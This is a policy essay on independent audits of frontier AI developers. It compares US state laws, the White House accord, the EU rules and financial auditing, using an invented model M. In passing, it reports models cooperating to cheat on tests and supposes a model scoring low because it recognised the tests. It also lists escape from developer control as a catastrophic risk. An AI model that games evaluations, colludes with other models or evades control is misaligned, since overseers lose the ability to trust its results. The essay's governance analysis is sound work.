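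California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

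New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Later amendments made it very similar to SB 53, though it gives companies less time to report serious incidents.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act would both have required annual audits.

These laws still matter for verification because they turn a company's published promises into legal duties. But somebody has to notice when a company breaks one. If a developer quietly skipped a biology test that its framework required, California's Attorney General would probably find out only from an employee or after an accident.

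| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

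### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

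The duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor who kept strictly to the wording could therefore ignore both, except that the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The framework duty and the audit duty both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that day would have no earlier period of compliance to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A report covering all of 2028 might well not appear until 2029.

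The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the accountancy profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Many of their requirements for planning, evidence and documentation would carry over to AI audits. But they do not cover how to bring out a model's hidden abilities or test a filter, and no generally accepted standard yet does.

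The Act does not specify a level of assurance either. One auditor might aim for reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit, while another might do something closer to AAL-1 and describe it as best practice. Both could claim to have complied, and a reader would have to study their methods to notice the difference.

### Who can do the audit, and what they can see

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably meet this test by having worked with a few specialists. The Act creates no licence for AI auditors, so the developer first judges their competence, and the state could later dispute the developer's choice.

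Under the Act, the developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest. Shares would clearly count, but free use of the developer's models or a large consulting contract might not. Unlike US law on financial audits, the Act has no list of services that an auditor may not sell to its client, no compulsory rotation, and no waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year.

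The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act, so M's developer would have to show its auditor the full risk assessment, not just the public version. However, the Act does not mention interviews, and a developer might argue that "materials" does not include its staff.

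In return, the developer can impose security rules. It can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or copying, keeping or removing documents. These precautions make sense for model weights or pathogen details. But if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would have hardly any working papers, and nobody could later check whether the audit was done properly. In the invented case of the untested fourth cloud service, the victims' lawyers might find no audit file.

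### What the public and the state receive

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

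This is more than most financial audit reports contain. But the Act does not define "material" or "substantially", and it does not provide for a disclaimer if the developer has withheld evidence. A conscientious auditor could still explain the problem in the report's methods section.

The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. It may first remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must explain each kind of redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

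The state agency in charge, which handles emergencies and homeland security, and the Attorney General also receive only a redacted copy. This is odd, because officials could surely be trusted with some information that the public should not see. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to obtain a full report or an auditor's working papers occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit, since it exempted these documents from public-records requests. But the Act requires no official to routinely compare the redacted report with the original. M's developer could black out an embarrassing finding, call it a trade secret, and have a fair chance of not being caught.

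Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which apply both to skipping the audit and to breaking the framework. A developer that skipped its first audit would pay at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. The maximum for a later violation is $3 million, about 0.004% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Bad publicity will probably do more to make developers comply than the fines will.

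The penalties also give developers a reason to write weaker frameworks. Suppose one company promises to test every model each month and misses a month, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and never does. The first company has broken the law, and its auditor's report may help prove it, while the second would be much harder to punish.

### Compliance and controls, but not adequacy

An Illinois auditor could check most of the factual claims about M, such as whether the developer ran the biology test, whether M scored 61%, and whether the right people approved the release. The ban on misleading statements extends the audit somewhat beyond compliance to accuracy. If the developer had tested five versions of M and published only the lowest score, the auditor could report that as a violation, unless the developer had acted reasonably and in good faith.

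The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the 70% cutoff makes sense. A developer's framework must describe how it defines its thresholds and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release. The auditor can confirm that the review took place, but does not have to give a second opinion on its conclusion. The auditor's recommendations are also supposed to be about ensuring compliance. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, by contrast, an auditor who thinks a benchmark is poor can say so in the comments.

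The Act does set how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, a threshold that an auditor could not leave to the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. But the Act does not specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to count.

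### What the computing threshold leaves out

All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps). A developer with 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 96 days of continuous training to reach that threshold.

A common rule of thumb is that initial training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (word or piece of a word) in the training data. If M has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total is:

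6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This is just under the threshold, but the Illinois definition also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and M would be a frontier model.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

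If Kaplan counted operations the way the Illinois law does, those models are not frontier models under the Act, however capable they are. Anthropic would not need to publish a report on them under Section 10, and the audit would probably not cover its promises about them.

Anthropic would still need an auditor if it had trained even one model above the threshold, because the Act defines a frontier developer by whether it trains such models. If a company trained ten models and two of them exceeded 10^26 operations, it would have to hire an auditor, but the auditor would have to examine only those two. If all ten were just below the threshold, the company would not need an auditor.

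If a company's framework also covers its smaller models, as Anthropic's does, an auditor would have difficulty treating a broken promise about one of them as a violation. The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and it defines those as risks from frontier models. A developer would therefore have a good argument that its promises about smaller models were voluntary.

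A developer can also stay under the limit by training a small model on answers written by a large one, since the definition does not mention the computing power used to write those answers. The definition also leaves out how long a model reasons when somebody uses it, though M might score 75% instead of 61% if it reasoned for longer. And as training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, when the audits begin.

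Legislators had sensible reasons for basing the threshold on computing power. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud company's bills provide some outside evidence. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what people care about, but it would lead to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer would also have to test a model to find out whether the law applied.

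A law could use both, covering every model above a lower computing limit, plus any model that a company with over $500 million in revenue considers one of its most capable. The second part would be easy to apply, since companies usually advertise which of their models is best. From January 2029, the Illinois agency must produce a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the Act, but these would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

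### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding and has no computing threshold. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use.

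The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino describes. They closely follow how a listed company controls its accounts.

| Layer in the accord | Closest equivalent in finance |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Internal controls, such as approving a customer's credit before shipping |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | The internal audit department |
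| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | The external auditor's opinion on internal controls |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers and receives their reports | The audit committee |

This structure is sensible because each layer can catch the previous layer's mistakes, and the auditor can report to directors who do not run the company. If every signatory had built all four layers by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff might not have taken weeks to notice that models were cooperating to cheat on tests.

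The accord lacks much of what makes financial auditing work, though. In finance, an outside board writes the accounting rules, a regulator inspects the auditors, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and companies that break the rules face penalties. Under the accord, the AI companies will meet regularly to develop the standards for judging their own controls. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

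It isn't clear what the auditor is supposed to examine. Mascellino says the auditor assesses whether the controls are working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. For M, the first task would mean checking whether the filter is on and staff respond to its alarms. The second would mean testing how M behaves. An auditor could do either task well without learning much about what the other would show.

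President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. He also compared the accord to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, The Straits Times reported. Such a board could become the missing inspector, but only if it had staff, access and some independence from the companies. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation affected the accord, but a regulator whose political allies received that much from a company's president would have trouble appearing independent.

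Not everyone thinks the lack of legal force is a flaw. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, while accepting that it leaves questions open. Companies can revise a voluntary standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law, which matters when nobody is sure how to do these audits. The accord's signatories also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

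### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until early December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the SEC and so knows financial auditing well. The White House then published the deadlines, which Stan lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
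- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company that meets the first deadline will therefore hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to use. This could help if the auditor pushes for standards that somebody can check. But an auditor that helped write a standard would be partly reviewing its own work. It would be safer for the auditor to comment on a draft, publish the comments, and let the company decide.

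Unless a company moves faster than it has to, it will also hire its auditor before the board committee first meets, whereas in finance the committee chooses the auditor. A company could easily fix this by giving its auditor a short first contract and letting the committee decide on the next one.

Four weeks is very little time to find an auditor in a field of a few hundred specialists, so some companies may relabel people they already work with as auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic both have evaluators on site, and the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems to allow them to fill the role. But METR's review of a single training run at OpenAI would not show whether the company's controls work in general.

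Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. By January the public may know the names of six auditors but nothing about their findings. The names would still be useful, because if a company later dropped its auditor, people would know whom to ask.

Fraud law can also give a voluntary promise some legal force. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue for fraud if the company told them that an auditor had approved its controls when none had.

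### A federal audit law

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), called the Great American AI Act in an earlier draft, would make outside verification part of federal law. Representative Trahan's office says in its summary that the bill includes a right to inspect records at any time. That would improve on Illinois law, which gives an auditor the materials it needs but no stated right to visit mid-year. An auditor who could inspect records at any time could watch M's developer decide on a release instead of reconstructing the decision months later.

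The bill has not become law. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

If the federal government adopts rules at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own, the state's agency can designate them, and a developer can then comply with the Illinois law by following them. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. The White House accord would not qualify because it has no binding requirements.

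This description of an equivalent audit includes incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not clearly cover. So a developer that chose the federal route could face a broader audit than one that stayed under the Illinois requirements.

Congress could also override the state laws altogether. Outsiders would be better off if it replaced the Illinois audit with a stronger one, but if it required no audit, they would lose the only compulsory one before it had started.

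### External evaluators in the EU

The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 would fall under the EU's rules but not the Illinois audit requirement. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. This power addresses much of the problem shown by Kaplan's statement.

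The AI Act requires companies to evaluate these models but does not require them to use outside evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does call for outside evaluators. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

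Under the Code, a company arranges for qualified, independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The company can skip the outside tests only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

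Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. If M's developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of M that does worse on every relevant test, repeating all the outside work would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a model that did badly because it recognised the tests would look safer than it was. The exception for failed searches gives developers little reason to help the field of evaluators grow. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there will have to find someone to do the work.

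The results go to the Commission's AI Office as part of a longer report on the model. If no outsider took part, the company has to justify this to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary.

This is still testing and not an audit, because the evaluators do not check whether the company followed its own framework. The Code leaves that assessment to the company. So the EU requires an annual independent audit of ChatGPT as a search engine, but not of the developer's safety framework for the models behind it.

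The EU's enforcement powers are much stronger than those of the US states. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

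The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model if the developer's documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. The developer would not choose these experts and could not dismiss them.

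## The argument for mandatory audits and the objections to it

Illinois has decided that the largest developers must have an audit. California, New York and the EU's AI Act have not gone that far. The argument for compulsory audits has five premises:

1. Other people rely on developers' safety claims and cannot check them.
2. Developers gain by making their models look safer than they are.
3. An outsider can check the claims soon enough and at a tolerable cost.
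4. The outsider will report honestly.
5. A bad report changes what the developer does.

If all of these are true, compulsory audits should reduce risk. But the last three are successive steps, and failure at any one can make the others useless. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault and an 80% chance of reporting it plainly, and the developer then has a 50% chance of fixing it. The audit gets the fault fixed only 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5). If the auditor always reported the faults it found plainly, that would rise to 30%. If instead the developer fixed 90% of the faults reported, it would rise to about 43%.

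### Claims that nobody else can check

Small businesses that build products on someone else's model have little bargaining power. The European think tank interface contrasts them with carmakers, which are usually big enough to demand certificates from their suppliers, whereas a start-up generally has to accept a large AI company's terms, "take it or leave it".

This does not show that audits should be compulsory, since developers might buy them anyway if enough customers cared. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum favours outside assessment "where appropriate". Financial history gives some support to relying on voluntary audits. The economist George Benston found that accountants audited about 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, several years before federal law required it.

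Lenders also charge companies less interest if their accounts are audited. In 2011 the accounting researcher Michael Minnis compared private American companies, most of which can choose whether to be audited. After allowing for differences such as size, profits and debts, he found that audited companies paid interest rates about 0.69 percentage points lower, which saves $69,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

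Part of this saving may come from the kind of company that chooses an audit. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied British private companies after a change in 2004 let many of them drop their audits. Companies that kept their audits got better credit ratings, even though the audits were no more thorough than before, and those that dropped them got worse ratings. Choosing to be audited had become a sign of creditworthiness. Companies cannot send that signal when audits are compulsory, so AI developers that already invite outsiders in would get less recognition for doing so.

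The market argument fails for catastrophes, though. A bank has a reason to insist on an audit because it loses its own money if it misjudges a borrower. People who might die in an epidemic have no contract with the developer of M, the invented model, and cannot offer it a lower interest rate in return for an audit. Customers who want M quickly and cheaply may even prefer to avoid the delay. The case for mandatory audits therefore rests mostly on protecting people who never use the product.

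### The reward for looking safe

Managers of audited companies admit that the temptation to mislead is common. For a 2013 paper, Ilia Dichev, John Graham and colleagues surveyed 169 chief financial officers of listed American companies. On average, the officers guessed that about a fifth of companies misrepresent their profits in any given period, typically by about 10% of earnings per share. They thought a fair amount of this misrepresentation understates profits. AI developers have mixed motives too, since a frightening model can impress investors. But when a safety finding would delay a release, playing it down is usually more profitable.

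US law offers a way to estimate what an outsider adds when managers already have to report on themselves. Nearly all listed companies must assess their own internal controls, but only the larger ones need an auditor to check the assessment. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated the effects of exempting small companies between 2007 and 2014. The exemption saved $388 million in audit fees. But some exempt companies failed to find or disclose weak controls, and lost an estimated $719 million in earnings because they did not fix them. Shareholders also learned late about problems that would have cut the companies' market value by $935 million. These estimates depend on a statistical model of which companies had hidden weaknesses, so they could be wrong by a large amount.

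Peter Iliev's 2010 study found a less favourable result. It compared companies just above and just below the size at which the control rules first applied, $75 million in shares held by outside investors. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the rules probably caused the differences between them. Companies above the threshold paid roughly twice as much for their audits and reported profits more cautiously, but on balance the rules lowered their market value.

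Complying with the rules costs less now. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that when companies lost their exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the checks were worth it for small companies. The fee hardly matters for a frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Both studies also suggest that an outside check makes managers' reports about themselves more accurate, or at least more cautious.

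### Checking in time

Suppose M's developer releases a new model every six weeks. If its auditor reports once a year, four months after the year ends, a model released in early January will have been in use for 16 months when the report appears. The average wait will be about ten months, during which the developer will release seven more models.

Financial auditors have a similar problem and partly solve it with a lighter review every quarter. Listed companies must also announce some major events within four business days. AI auditors would need a faster process than either of these.

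One option is continuous monitoring, in which software does part of the auditor's work every day. For example, it could compare the number of exchanges a model answered with the number that the safety filter screened. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers missed roughly 400,000 contractor exchanges a day. A daily comparison might well have revealed the gap in the first week, without the auditor having to read anyone's conversations. However, the software would need access to all the traffic, and someone would have to investigate its alarms.

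Another option is a review triggered by an event, such as a new model, an unusually large training run, a security incident, a change to the safety framework or a decision to switch off a safeguard. The auditor then examines only what has changed. This works best if the auditor's monitoring can detect the event, so that the auditor does not have to wait for the developer to report it.

The auditor could also pick three of the nine releases at random afterwards and check whether the developer followed its procedures for each. If the developer had skipped a required test for one release, the auditor would have a one in three chance of choosing that release. If it had skipped tests for three releases, the chance of choosing at least one of them would be about 76%. With a heavy penalty, these odds would be a reasonable deterrent.

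These methods suit records and controls, but they do not help much with the slow work of inventing a harder biology test or deciding whether M's 70% cutoff still makes sense. So an outsider can probably check compliance in time, but may not finish a thorough assessment of a new model's dangers until after its successor is released. There is also no agreement on how much work an adequate audit requires. California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for one (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

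### Whether the auditor will be honest

Auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. A law that makes developers hire auditors but lets them choose which ones would therefore produce more reports without making them more honest. It could even make the average report worse, because companies forced to buy an audit may just want the cheapest and friendliest one, whereas those that volunteer may want to learn something.

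The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests creating a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees, and assign them to audits. Because the fee scheme would be opt-in, a developer that expected a bad result might stay out. Congress could fix this by requiring the largest developers to participate.

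### What makes a bad report hurt

If an auditor gives an adverse opinion on a listed company's accounts, the SEC will not normally accept them, so the company has in effect failed to file. The company then has trouble selling new shares, and the stock exchange can start removing its existing ones from trading. Lenders may also be able to demand their money back, because loan contracts often require accounts with a clean opinion. Most of these parties can act on the auditor's opinion without working out for themselves how bad the accounts are.

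Companies therefore nearly always correct their accounts before the auditor signs, and adverse opinions on accounts are very rare. Much of the benefit of an audit comes from these corrections, which readers of the final report don't see.

Adverse opinions on internal controls are more common because the SEC accepts them. They harm companies less but still cost them money. Jeong-Bon Kim and colleagues found in 2011 that banks charged companies with control weaknesses about 0.28 percentage points more in interest, or $280,000 a year on a $100 million loan.

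Little of this happens to an AI developer. Outside evaluators have published many worrying findings, and the public record shows no fix for most of them. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. Her main question is what happens after a bad finding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

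The Center for Democracy and Technology has published a list of eight "factors" needed for outside assessment to be effective. Bogen, a co-author of the list, said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She asked for measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the right outsiders, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities.

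A government could give a bad report the most serious consequences by making a model's release depend on it. M could not go on sale until its developer had dealt with the finding or a regulator had overruled it. But then a disputed judgement about the 70% cutoff could cost the developer a fortune, and the auditor would be under great pressure to soften it. A safer rule would block a release automatically only for definite failures, such as a missing test or a disabled filter, and let a regulator settle disputed judgements by a fixed deadline. A rule about releases would also miss models used only inside the company. Broadband Breakfast lists proposals in California that might fill some of that gap, because they would require outside oversight and give the state emergency power to shut systems down.

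Fines have to be large to outweigh the rewards of releasing on time. Suppose M would add 5% to a developer's annual sales of $50 billion. A month's delay would cost the developer about $208 million in sales, roughly 70 times the $3 million maximum fine in Illinois for a violation after the first. A fine set as a share of sales, as in the EU, would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

Insurers could respond to a bad report by charging more or refusing cover. This would work only if the developer needed the insurance, but a law could require it, as US law does for nuclear power plants.

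Procurement may be the easiest place to start because it needs no new law. Any government department, bank or hospital can make a clean audit report a contractual condition of buying from a developer. Desai wants buyers to ask which safeguards the assessor examined and which it left out. A buyer that asked only whether there had been an audit would mostly encourage developers to get a narrow one.

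### Who may read the report

No one can impose these penalties without seeing the finding. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors should not keep results from regulators, and compares a sealed report to a solved crime that never reaches the prosecutor. In *Assessing the Assessments* (2025), the privacy group EPIC treats submission to regulators and public access as separate requirements.

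The financial auditor's opinion on the furniture maker is only a few pages long and contains no trade secrets, so nothing needs redacting, and the company cannot edit it. An AI auditor could likewise write a short public opinion stating what it examined, what it concluded and what it could not see. The developer could propose redactions to the longer report but not to the opinion. A regulator with the unredacted report could check whether the developer had removed dangerous details or just embarrassing ones.

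### False comfort

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the AI evaluation industry, thinks its current standards mostly give an appearance of independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the example of a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, it offers him a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

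Even honest audits could do harm if people trusted them too much. Suppose 20 out of 100 safety claims are seriously wrong, and auditors pass every sound claim but catch only half of the wrong ones. Ten of the 90 claims that pass are wrong, so a claim that has passed has about an 11% chance of being wrong, instead of 20%. But if customers took "audited" to mean "safe" and gave audited models twice as much risky work, the expected harm per model would be slightly higher than with no audit.

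This objection is hard to dismiss because nobody knows how much less careful customers would become. Clear statements of what an audit covers would help, though many people will never read them. Most of the loopholes that Bak-Coleman identifies can be fixed, and finance already has rules for auditors whose relatives own shares in a client or who take jobs with one. The exception is an evaluator's fear of losing future access, which disclosure cannot fix. Mandatory audits by assigned auditors would address that fear better than any voluntary standard, because the developer could not drop an auditor for criticizing it.

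### Protecting companies instead of the public

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen in court. *Liability rules and standards*, published by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology, notes that information from accountability measures can help people bring cases but can also help companies defend themselves.

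Audits can also protect companies politically, because a developer with a clean report can tell legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary, even if the audit checked only whether the developer kept its own promises. CDT objects that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. For example, an audit of M's pathogen filter would not help a job applicant whom a biased system had wrongly rejected.

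The best reply is that an audit should count as evidence in court but never give a company immunity, which is roughly the approach California took in its law on verification organisations. Victims should also be able to use the audit files. No rule can stop a company from boasting about a narrow audit, but a regulator could require its advertisements to state the level of assurance and what the auditor did not examine.

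### Entrenching the largest developers

CDT's paper on third-party assessment also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that keep new competitors out. A $1 million audit would take 0.002% of annual revenue from a developer that brings in $50 billion, but 20% from a start-up that brings in $5 million. The small listed companies that Iliev studied had a milder version of this problem.

A revenue threshold largely solves this problem. The state laws so far set theirs at $500 million, and a developer with that much revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the same audit. Desai also wants requirements to match the risk so that smaller developers can take part.

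Exempting small companies from audits assumes that they cannot build dangerous models, which becomes less certain every year as training gets cheaper. If a small company had an unusually capable model, the government could require an audit and pay for the audit itself.

The standards themselves could also protect large developers from competition. If the largest developers help write them, the standards may require the tests and paperwork that those companies already have. A new company with a simpler and safer design could then fail an audit because it lacked a department it did not need. Publishing drafts and giving smaller companies seats on the standards board would reduce this risk, though large companies could still have more influence because they can send more people to the meetings.

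### Government standards and direct inspection

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. The letter is on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Its signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, which rarely campaign together.

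The signatories want audits to be compulsory and independent, and they want Congress to let states add stronger rules. They object to companies writing the standard that the auditor applies. This objection is probably the most important correction to the five premises, because all five could hold and M's developer could still pass an honest, timely audit against a framework that permits too much.

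Other proposals would involve the government more directly. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access for the government with a compulsory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Government inspectors share the advantages of government testers, such as access to secret information about weapons, and the law can also give them the power to stop a release.

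Government reviewers also have weaknesses. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computer systems, so it may want some of the same abilities it would be judging. Its findings would also often be secret. Another coalition letter, dated 9 September and published by ARI (2026), objected that the government was keeping its existing voluntary framework for reviewing AI models confidential. If nobody outside can read the criteria or the results, the public has to trust the agency instead of the company.

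The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral, expert oversight. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. The Federation therefore wants agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the work themselves. But political pressure could also affect the agencies overseeing the auditors, as the recent changes at the PCAOB suggest.

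Inspectors can also find problems without getting them fixed. Large American banks have both private auditors and government examiners. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, two weeks after its auditor, KPMG, signed a clean opinion. The bank had 31 open findings from its examiners when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems.

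A government could combine the two systems by writing the standards, testing models itself where the work requires secret knowledge, and inspecting the files of private auditors who do the rest. Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body for testing models before release, following a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The SEC supervises that authority and has to approve most of its rules. Without a similar supervisor, an AI version would leave the companies in charge of the standards again.
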